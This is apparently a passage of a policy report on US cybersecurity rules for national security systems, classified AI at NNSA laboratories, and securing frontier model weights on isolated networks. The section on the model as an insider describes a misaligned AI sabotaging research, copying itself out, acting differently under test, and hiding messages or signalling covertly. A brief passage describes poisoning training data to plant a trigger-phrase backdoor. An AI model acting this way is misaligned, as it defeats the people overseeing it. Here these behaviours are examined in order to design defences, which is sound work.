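While the department was limiting its own assessors, the White House strengthened oversight from outside the department. On June 12, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), which the White House published as *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*. It rescinds a 2022 memorandum from President Biden and the 1990 directive that had governed these systems.

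The memorandum replaces the Defense Department with a member of the National Security Council's staff as chair of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). The committee's four members are the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the director of national intelligence, the director of the White House budget office and the director of the NSA, each acting through a deputy or a chief information officer. The secretary of energy is not a member and is not among the officials who may recommend advisors, though the committee may add more advisors.

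Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with every directive and standard the committee issues. The Energy Department already required its classified systems to follow the committee's rules, so this requirement alone changes little at Los Alamos. In a more practical change, the committee may now order an agency head to take any lawful action on a system to protect it from a known or reasonably suspected threat.

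The director of the NSA, who serves as National Manager for national security systems, can issue an emergency directive without waiting for the committee. The threat must be substantial, or there must be intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to attack such systems. The 2022 memorandum had already given the agency this authority, and the NSA had already used it. The new memorandum ends the NSA's power to issue lasting "binding operational directives". The committee must decide which of the existing ones to keep and reissue them as its own, and the NSA must then withdraw its versions.

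An emergency directive can apply to a laboratory because it covers systems that others operate on an agency's behalf. The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) notes that the contractor doesn't have to consent. If a flaw like the one in SharePoint turned up in software on the laboratories' classified networks, the NSA could order the secretary of energy to have it patched or the affected servers switched off, and NNSA would pass the order on to the contractors. The authorizing official would still have to decide whether the change was large enough to need a new approval.

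The NSA may also examine a national security system for weaknesses that a foreign power could exploit, after telling the chief information officer of the agency that owns it. It sets requirements for cross-domain solutions through the committee and tests the products before they go on the approved list.

### Which overseer NNSA answers to

NNSA builds weapons for the military but belongs to a civilian department. The White House did not directly say whether NNSA is a civilian agency, but it defines civilian agencies as all agencies except the Department of War and those in the intelligence community. NNSA is part of the Energy Department and isn't an intelligence agency, so it counts as civilian. The director of the budget office therefore oversees its compliance with the rules for national security systems, working through the federal chief information officer and with support from the NSA.

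Another passage supports this reading. The White House told the committee to report on classified cloud computing for civilian agencies in coordination with four departments. For three of them it named the department's own chief information officer, but for Energy it named NNSA's.

Intelligence systems at the same laboratories come under different supervision. The memorandum exempts agency components in the intelligence community from the budget office's oversight, and the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is one of them. The budget office could therefore oversee a weapons supercomputer at Livermore but not an intelligence system there.

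The arrangement gives NNSA's classified systems a permanent overseer outside the Energy Department. The budget office receives a summary of the yearly evaluation and can now use NSA experts to collect measurements and assess systems directly. The NSA may also assign staff to the federal chief information officer's office.

How much oversight this adds depends on how much the two agencies use it. The White House wrote that the NSA's support "may include" direct assessments, but it set no minimum number and made the whole policy subject to available funds. It also did not ask anyone to review individual authorities to operate. The budget office could meet its duty by collecting figures from the department, whose figures have been wrong before.

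The new inventories could improve those figures. Each agency must keep a list of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the NSA. At a minimum, it must report how many information systems it has, and how many of them are and are not national security systems. This will take real work at the Energy Department, since KPMG found that it had no complete inventory of its information systems. But a count of systems would not reveal equipment missing from a counted system's security plan, like the ten servers that auditors found in 2008.

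### Deadlines through December 2026

The memorandum set most of its deadlines in days from June 12. The dates below assume that each earlier step finished on time.

| Date in 2026 | What was due | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| July 12 | Revise the committee's operating procedures | CNSS |
| August 11 | Publish priorities for the next calendar year, and set up a group to settle which civilian systems count as national security systems | CNSS |
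| August 11 | Recommend standards for reporting incidents | NSA |
| August 11 | Draw up any agreements needed to lend NSA staff to the federal chief information officer | NSA and budget office |
| September 10 | Review all existing committee policies, and report on classified cloud computing | CNSS |
| October 10 | Adopt the incident reporting standards, and ask cloud providers for secure settings | CNSS |
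| December 9 | Finish withdrawing or reconciling old policies | CNSS |
| December 9 | Update incident response policies to match the new standards | Agencies |

By early December every deadline except the last two had passed, but there was no public confirmation that the committee, the NSA or the budget office had met any of them. They may have met them all, since the committee shares its guidance with the owners and operators of these systems through a portal that has unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions. The National Law Review listed many of the dates in August without reporting whether anyone had met them. It also said agencies had until August 11 to update their incident response policies, but that was the NSA's deadline for recommending the standards. The laboratories can't align their plans with the standards until the committee releases the final version.

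## What the same regime would require of AI training on an isolated network

The rules on classified computing apply to the weapons laboratories because the government owns them and pays contractors to run them. AI companies own or rent their data centers and train most of their models on unclassified data. Such a company could build a larger cluster than any at Los Alamos, cut it off from the internet and run it without federal authorization. But the laboratories now run commercial AI models on classified networks, and the White House has told agencies to plan secure facilities for much larger models.

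### When a private developer comes under the rules

Department of Energy orders apply to companies only through contracts. If NNSA hired an AI company to train a model, the contract would include the cybersecurity rules. If a laboratory's operating contractor hired the company instead, the contractor would have to pass the basic rules on to it.

If the training used classified data, the rest of the regime would apply, because the system processing that data would be a national security system even in a privately owned building. The department has long approved classified computers at some companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

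Congress would have to pass a law to impose this regime on a company that has no government contract and holds no classified data. The presidential order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official generally can't classify a company's own model just because it is powerful. NSPM-12, the June 2026 memorandum on classified systems, covers systems that companies run on an agency's behalf but not those they run for themselves.

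### AI models on the laboratories' classified networks

In May 2025 OpenAI delivered o3, one of its reasoning models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. The briefcases held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copied them would have the model. The laboratory installed o3 on Venado, a supercomputer with 3,480 Nvidia superchips, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an account of a January 2026 visit.

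Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network so that the model could help with weapons work, and announced in August that researchers at the NNSA laboratories were sharing it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The move interrupted some open research projects, which is a large part of the reason for the two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

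In June 2026 NNSA announced that it had set up a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud to receive what NNSA (2026) called "enterprise authorization" for such data, which presumably means that one approval serves all the weapons sites. The cloud will host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, a program that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. NNSA did not name the models that would run there or the official who approved the cloud.

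Laboratories that put weapons codes in the cloud would inherit Amazon's controls as well as NNSA's, so a single fault could affect all of those laboratories.

Los Alamos also runs Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents on its classified network. Terrier finds documents relevant to a question and uses them to answer it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. One obstacle to launching it was making sure that users had the clearance and need to know for the files it could open, according to *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026).

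It is less clear how much the laboratories have trained AI on classified data. Vox described the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI but gave no details. The best-documented case is Chandler, a language model that the three weapons laboratories trained together without pooling their data. Sandia announced the prototype in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025).

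In this method, called federated learning, each laboratory trained a copy of the same model on its own data. At the end of each phase, software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next phase. The researchers wanted to share the model without sharing the data, and they started from Meta's Llama models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, according to Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*.

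Carlson called the data proprietary, not classified. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation program, said the agency would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets", according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

### How trained weights are classified

The copy of o3 on Venado has the same weights as OpenAI's copy, which isn't classified. Los Alamos still has to protect its copy at the classification level of the network it is on, as it does with any unclassified file there.

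Training on classified data changes the weights. Restricted Data remains Restricted Data in any format, and language models can memorize parts of what they train on, so the safe assumption is that the new weights have the highest classification and every Sigma category found in the training data. Someone trained in classification could decide otherwise, but would have little evidence for doing so. They can't inspect 70 billion numbers for secrets the way they can inspect a graph, and thousands of test questions might miss a secret that a better question would draw out. Sandia's researchers were still working on how to keep Chandler from memorizing or reproducing the laboratories' data.

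Need to know is the harder problem because training blends documents together. Terrier keeps its documents as separate files, so software can check whether a user may open each one. If a laboratory trained a model on reports from five Sigma categories, any user might get an answer that drew on all five, so the laboratory could safely admit only people approved for all of them. It could instead train a separate model for each category, or train only on material that every user may see and leave the rest to a tool like Terrier.

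Federated learning doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights Sandia sends to Livermore may reveal some of Sandia's data. If that data were classified, the laboratories would have to treat each exchange of weights as a transfer of the data itself until someone could show that the weights didn't reveal it.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their models on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Two months earlier, The Decoder reported that the department also planned to let companies train models on classified data in accredited data centers. Until then, companies could use their models on classified data but not train them on it. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff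 with clearances and test the process on unclassified data first.

### Security levels for a model's weights

Most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) contain no government secrets, so the classification rules don't help a company decide how well to protect them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, proposes a separate scale with five security levels, each adding to the one below.

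| Security level | Attackers that a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND researchers counted almost 40 ways to steal a model and, according to SecurityWeek, concluded that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. Later work on level 5 has therefore focused on isolated networks.

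The most detailed attempt at a security standard for AI is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies. It describes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The draft builds on the same NIST catalog of controls that the weapons laboratories use, and it borrows the intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms.

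The draft standard requires all development, training and internal use of the model to happen on a network with no outside connections. Smaller networks inside it, called "weight enclaves", hold the weights and run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying out the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the copying. Each enclave has to fit in one facility.

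RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a level 5 facility that developers could start building with proven technology. The design covers inference, the use of a trained model, and relies on fixed software and one-way links. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in data.

### An invented cluster called Birch

Suppose an AI company builds Birch for NNSA. Birch has 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the computation in training, and the company will use it to train a model partly on Secret Restricted Data. Like Alder, Birch is imaginary, and the figures below are assumptions meant to show roughly how big each problem is.

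| Assumption | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 5 percent of the accelerators fail each year | Staff replace about 14 a day |
| An accelerator costs $30,000 | The chips cost $3 billion, and a year's failures cost $150 million |
| The chips stay useful for four years | Each idle day wastes about $2 million |
| 100 terabytes of training data enter over a 10-gigabit one-way link | The transfer takes about 22 hours |
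| Automatic checks flag 0.01 percent of a billion documents, and a person spends a minute on each | The review takes about 1,700 hours |
| The weights fill 2 terabytes, and data can leave at 1 megabit a second | Copying out the weights takes about 185 days |

Birch would go through the same seven steps as Alder, from preparation to monitoring, but its size and frequent changes would make them harder to carry out.

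Each replacement changes the inventory, even if it doesn't require a new authority to operate. If staff made 5,000 replacements in a year and recorded 99 percent of them correctly, the inventory would contain about 50 mistakes by the end of that year, so the authorizing official shouldn't accept an inventory that people update by hand.

A better method is for each accelerator to identify itself with a cryptographic key when it starts, and for the cluster to reject any chip not on the list. Thiergart and colleagues require this inside weight enclaves. They also want accelerators to protect their memory from the computer they are installed in, which current commercial chips don't fully do. Manufacturers need years to design such features into a chip, so a company that asked for them when ordering Birch would be too late.

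Like Alder's faulty drives, the failed chips can't simply go back to the manufacturer. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the chip also has small permanent memories. If a chip no longer starts, staff can't confirm that those memories have been erased. If the official doesn't approve an erasure method, the company must store or destroy up to $150 million worth of hardware a year.

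The timing of the approval could cost more. If the assessors waited until all of Birch was ready and then tested it for three months, the company would lose about $185 million worth of the chips' useful life. It would press for approval in blocks of, say, 20,000 accelerators. That is reasonable if the assessors test the first block thoroughly and sample the others, and if the official signs for each block.

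The company could avoid much of this by doing most of the training on public data at an ordinary data center. It could then carry the resulting weights in and use a much smaller classified cluster for the last stage, on Restricted Data. OpenAI's briefcases show that such a delivery works. This approach would protect the government's secrets, but the company would have trained most of a valuable model on a less protected network. Isolating the whole of Birch makes sense only if the weights need level 5 protection even before they are trained on Restricted Data.

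### Bringing in data

Data would enter Birch through a link built to carry it in only one direction. The 22-hour estimate assumes that the link runs at full speed without errors. The receiver can't request lost data, so the sender might transmit everything twice, which would take 44 hours. That is acceptable for a large collection of text, but a petabyte of video, ten times as much data, would take more than nine days to send once.

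Checking the training data takes longer. The laboratories scan incoming files for malicious code, but a saboteur can corrupt an AI model with ordinary text. A few planted documents might train the model to write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears, and a virus scanner would not detect them.

Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically and have people review what the software flags. On Birch's assumptions, that review would take ten people about a month, though the draft standard lets an organization review a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no known method reliably catches data planted by a sophisticated attacker. An authorizing official would therefore have to accept a risk that nobody can measure, and should at least record who supplied each batch so that staff can trace and remove it later.

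### Cleared staff, vendors and software updates

Everyone who could read Birch's weights or its classified training data would have to hold a clearance and have a need to know. Clearances generally go to US citizens, and AI companies employ many people who aren't. Birch's company could put its uncleared researchers on a separate network, as Los Alamos eventually did with foreign nationals, and let them test ideas on small models there. Cleared colleagues would then copy the useful code to the isolated network.

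A private company without classified work can't get clearances for its staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose a substitute with five levels of vetting. It uses a questionnaire modeled on the government's form and adds interviews for the most sensitive jobs. They doubt that private vetting could stop a top-priority operation by a hostile state, and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

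The rules would require two fully vetted people to be present inside the most secure areas at all times, and an escort for every vendor. If each of Birch's 14 daily replacements took two people an hour, the work would use 28 hours of staff time a day. That is a minor expense on a $3 billion machine, if the company can find enough people who pass the vetting.

Vendor support is a bigger worry because a fault can stop the whole training run. The manufacturer's engineers would normally log in remotely or ask for the machine's diagnostic files. On Birch they could do neither, and a diagnostic file might contain fragments of what was in memory at the time of the fault. The company should settle how support will work before it buys any equipment. It could have the manufacturer station cleared engineers on site and agree on a short list of error codes, which a trained employee could check and send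 out in minutes.

Software on a training cluster changes every day, and the rules require a new approval whenever a change is significant for security. Reviewing every edit to the training code would stop the work, but an official who reviewed none would soon know little about the system. The two-part network in the SL5 draft could avoid both problems. Researchers could try new code freely on the wider isolated network, which holds no weights to steal. Inside the enclave, the official would approve the method for testing and signing code, and would expect to hear about any change to that method, the access controls or the job-scheduling software.

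### Marking and logging the weight files

A training run regularly saves its progress so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. If Birch saved a copy every two hours for 90 days, it would create 1,080 files, and any of the last hundred would be nearly as useful to a thief as the final version. Staff should delete old copies automatically and record each deletion.

Weight files are easier to mark and inventory than the documents on a laboratory's classified network, because there are far fewer and one program creates them. That program could label each file with its classification, its Sigma categories, the data used in training and a cryptographic fingerprint that reveals any later change. A log would record every time someone read, copied or deleted a file. As on Alder, a server that the cluster's administrators don't control should keep a copy of the log.

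The limit on outgoing data is the last defense. At 1 megabit a second, about 11 gigabytes can leave Birch each day, enough for a huge amount of text. Thiergart and colleagues list the right limit among their open questions. A 1-megabit limit would also hinder federated training. Sending Chandler's 70 billion weights once, at two bytes each, would take about 13 days, so the laboratories would have to carry encrypted drives between sites.

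Limiting how fast data can leave Birch protects the model's weights because they are so large. It does not protect any Restricted Data the model may have memorized, since an important detail about a warhead can fit in one sentence. Someone would still have to check the outgoing data for classified content.

### An approval from outside the company

Birch would need approval from a federal official. Thiergart and colleagues would instead let the company's own chief security officer, or the manager of site security, certify its facilities. They list as an open question whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation.

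GAO found many weaknesses that Los Alamos's own tests had missed, which suggests that internal testing is not enough. A chief security officer who refused to approve Birch would cost their employer about $2 million a day.

But the government would struggle to supply the reviewers. NNSA has been losing federal staff, and few federal employees have tested an AI cluster of this size. NNSA could hire an outside company to do the technical tests, as long as its own official chose the testers and read their report. The testers could start from NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft that compares the threats to AI data centers with the protections in place, drawing on NIST's experience with supercomputers.

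### The model as a possible insider

An AI system that helped with research on Birch would have much the same access as an employee, including the ability to read files, write code and start jobs. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or that an enemy has tampered with as a kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself off the network. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat, though they expect many of the defenses against spies to work against it too.

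By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could find unknown software flaws and break into well-defended test networks without human help. Such a model would start with the skills of the knowledgeable insider that GAO warned about at Los Alamos.

Some of the existing rules carry over easily. Birch's staff could give each AI system its own account, let it open only the files that the person using it may open, and record everything it does. They could run the model through an interface that returns answers but never lets it read its own weights. They could also treat the code it writes as untrusted and run it only in a confined part of the network.

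Other rules don't carry over well. A background investigation looks at someone's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and a model has none of these. Developers can test a model's behavior, but it might behave differently if it recognized the test. Separation of duties assumes two people are unlikely to share the same bad intentions. If one copy of a model writes code and another copy reviews it, a hidden fault in the model could affect both, so a person or a very different model should do the review.

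Isolation makes escape harder but does little against sabotage, which can succeed without anything leaving the network. A model could make a small change to a simulation code that leaves the results plausible but wrong, the same danger that led Alder's official to rate integrity high. It could also hide information in text that a person later approves for release. Thiergart and colleagues consider that an advanced model might communicate by varying the electromagnetic signals from its hardware, and they cite this as one reason to put the racks in shielded enclosures.

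### What the White House asked for in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, a week before NSPM-12, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Most of its deadlines were 90 or 120 days away, which meant September 3 or October 3. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies had to produce:

- a roadmap for access to advanced computing, including AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements" (90 days);
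- a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, from the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office (90 days);
- partnerships to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI (120 days);
- basic AI security practices and standard testing methods for national security agencies (120 days).

The policy on AI in national security systems matters most to the laboratories because their classified computers must already follow the committee's rules. The roadmap could lead to something like Birch, but the White House made the facilities dependent on available funding and didn't specify how secure they should be.

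The government may offer "willing" private developers threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint attack exercises and better protection for their data centers, but nothing obliges a company to accept or to isolate its training. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which would apply only to companies that sell to the government.

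Two of the White House's aims conflict on an isolated network. It wants to be sure that no company can disable or alter a model the military depends on, and isolation helps because OpenAI, for example, can't remotely change the copy of o3 on Venado. But the White House also wants national security staff to have models as advanced as those the public uses. Each new version has to be carried in, tested and perhaps approved again, while the public gets it at once.

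The memorandum also calls for agencies to exchange data and models between their secure networks. Before sharing a model trained on classified data, an agency would have to determine who may receive the weights.

### Whether frontier training needs this much isolation

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 security levels, makes the best case for government-grade isolation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a determined effort by the most capable states. Nevo doesn't expect companies to fix this alone, because a company suffers only part of the harm if an enemy steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

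Nevo therefore proposes that the government study the idea, build small pilot facilities for running models, and then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones. The government would own the facilities and operate them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's laboratories.

Two other reports support parts of this argument. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither data centers nor AI companies could stop a state from stealing weights. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites hold so much value that they will attract hostile states and sophisticated insiders. Thiergart and colleagues are concerned with companies close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a rival state than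 any product the companies sell. They want companies to start work on buildings and chips now, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

The White House takes the opposite view on speed. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and it wants the best models in use without delay. Isolation also has drawbacks. Venado's move to a classified network ended access for open research projects, and RAND's researchers acknowledge that fixed software and limited connections make their design unsuitable for general use. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

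Some evidence also suggests that isolating the weights protects the wrong thing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can pass on an important technique in a short conversation. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas "everybody knows what's going on" in AI. Neither RAND nor Fairchild argued against isolation, but a developer that isolated its weights perfectly could still lose its lead when an engineer changed jobs.

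How much that matters depends on the thief. A state with its own large clusters might gain more from the methods, since it could use them to train a better model. A group without such clusters couldn't use the methods but could run stolen weights, which takes far fewer chips than training. Isolation protects most against groups without large clusters and against anyone who wants the model immediately.

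The two sides disagree about whether isolation would do more to preserve a developer's lead than to shorten it. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a hostile state, isolation would shorten that lead by three months, and a theft would eliminate it. If isolation always prevented theft, it would preserve more of the lead on average whenever the chance of theft without it was above one half. The threshold would be lower if a stolen model could do serious damage, and higher if insiders could still steal the weights from an isolated network.
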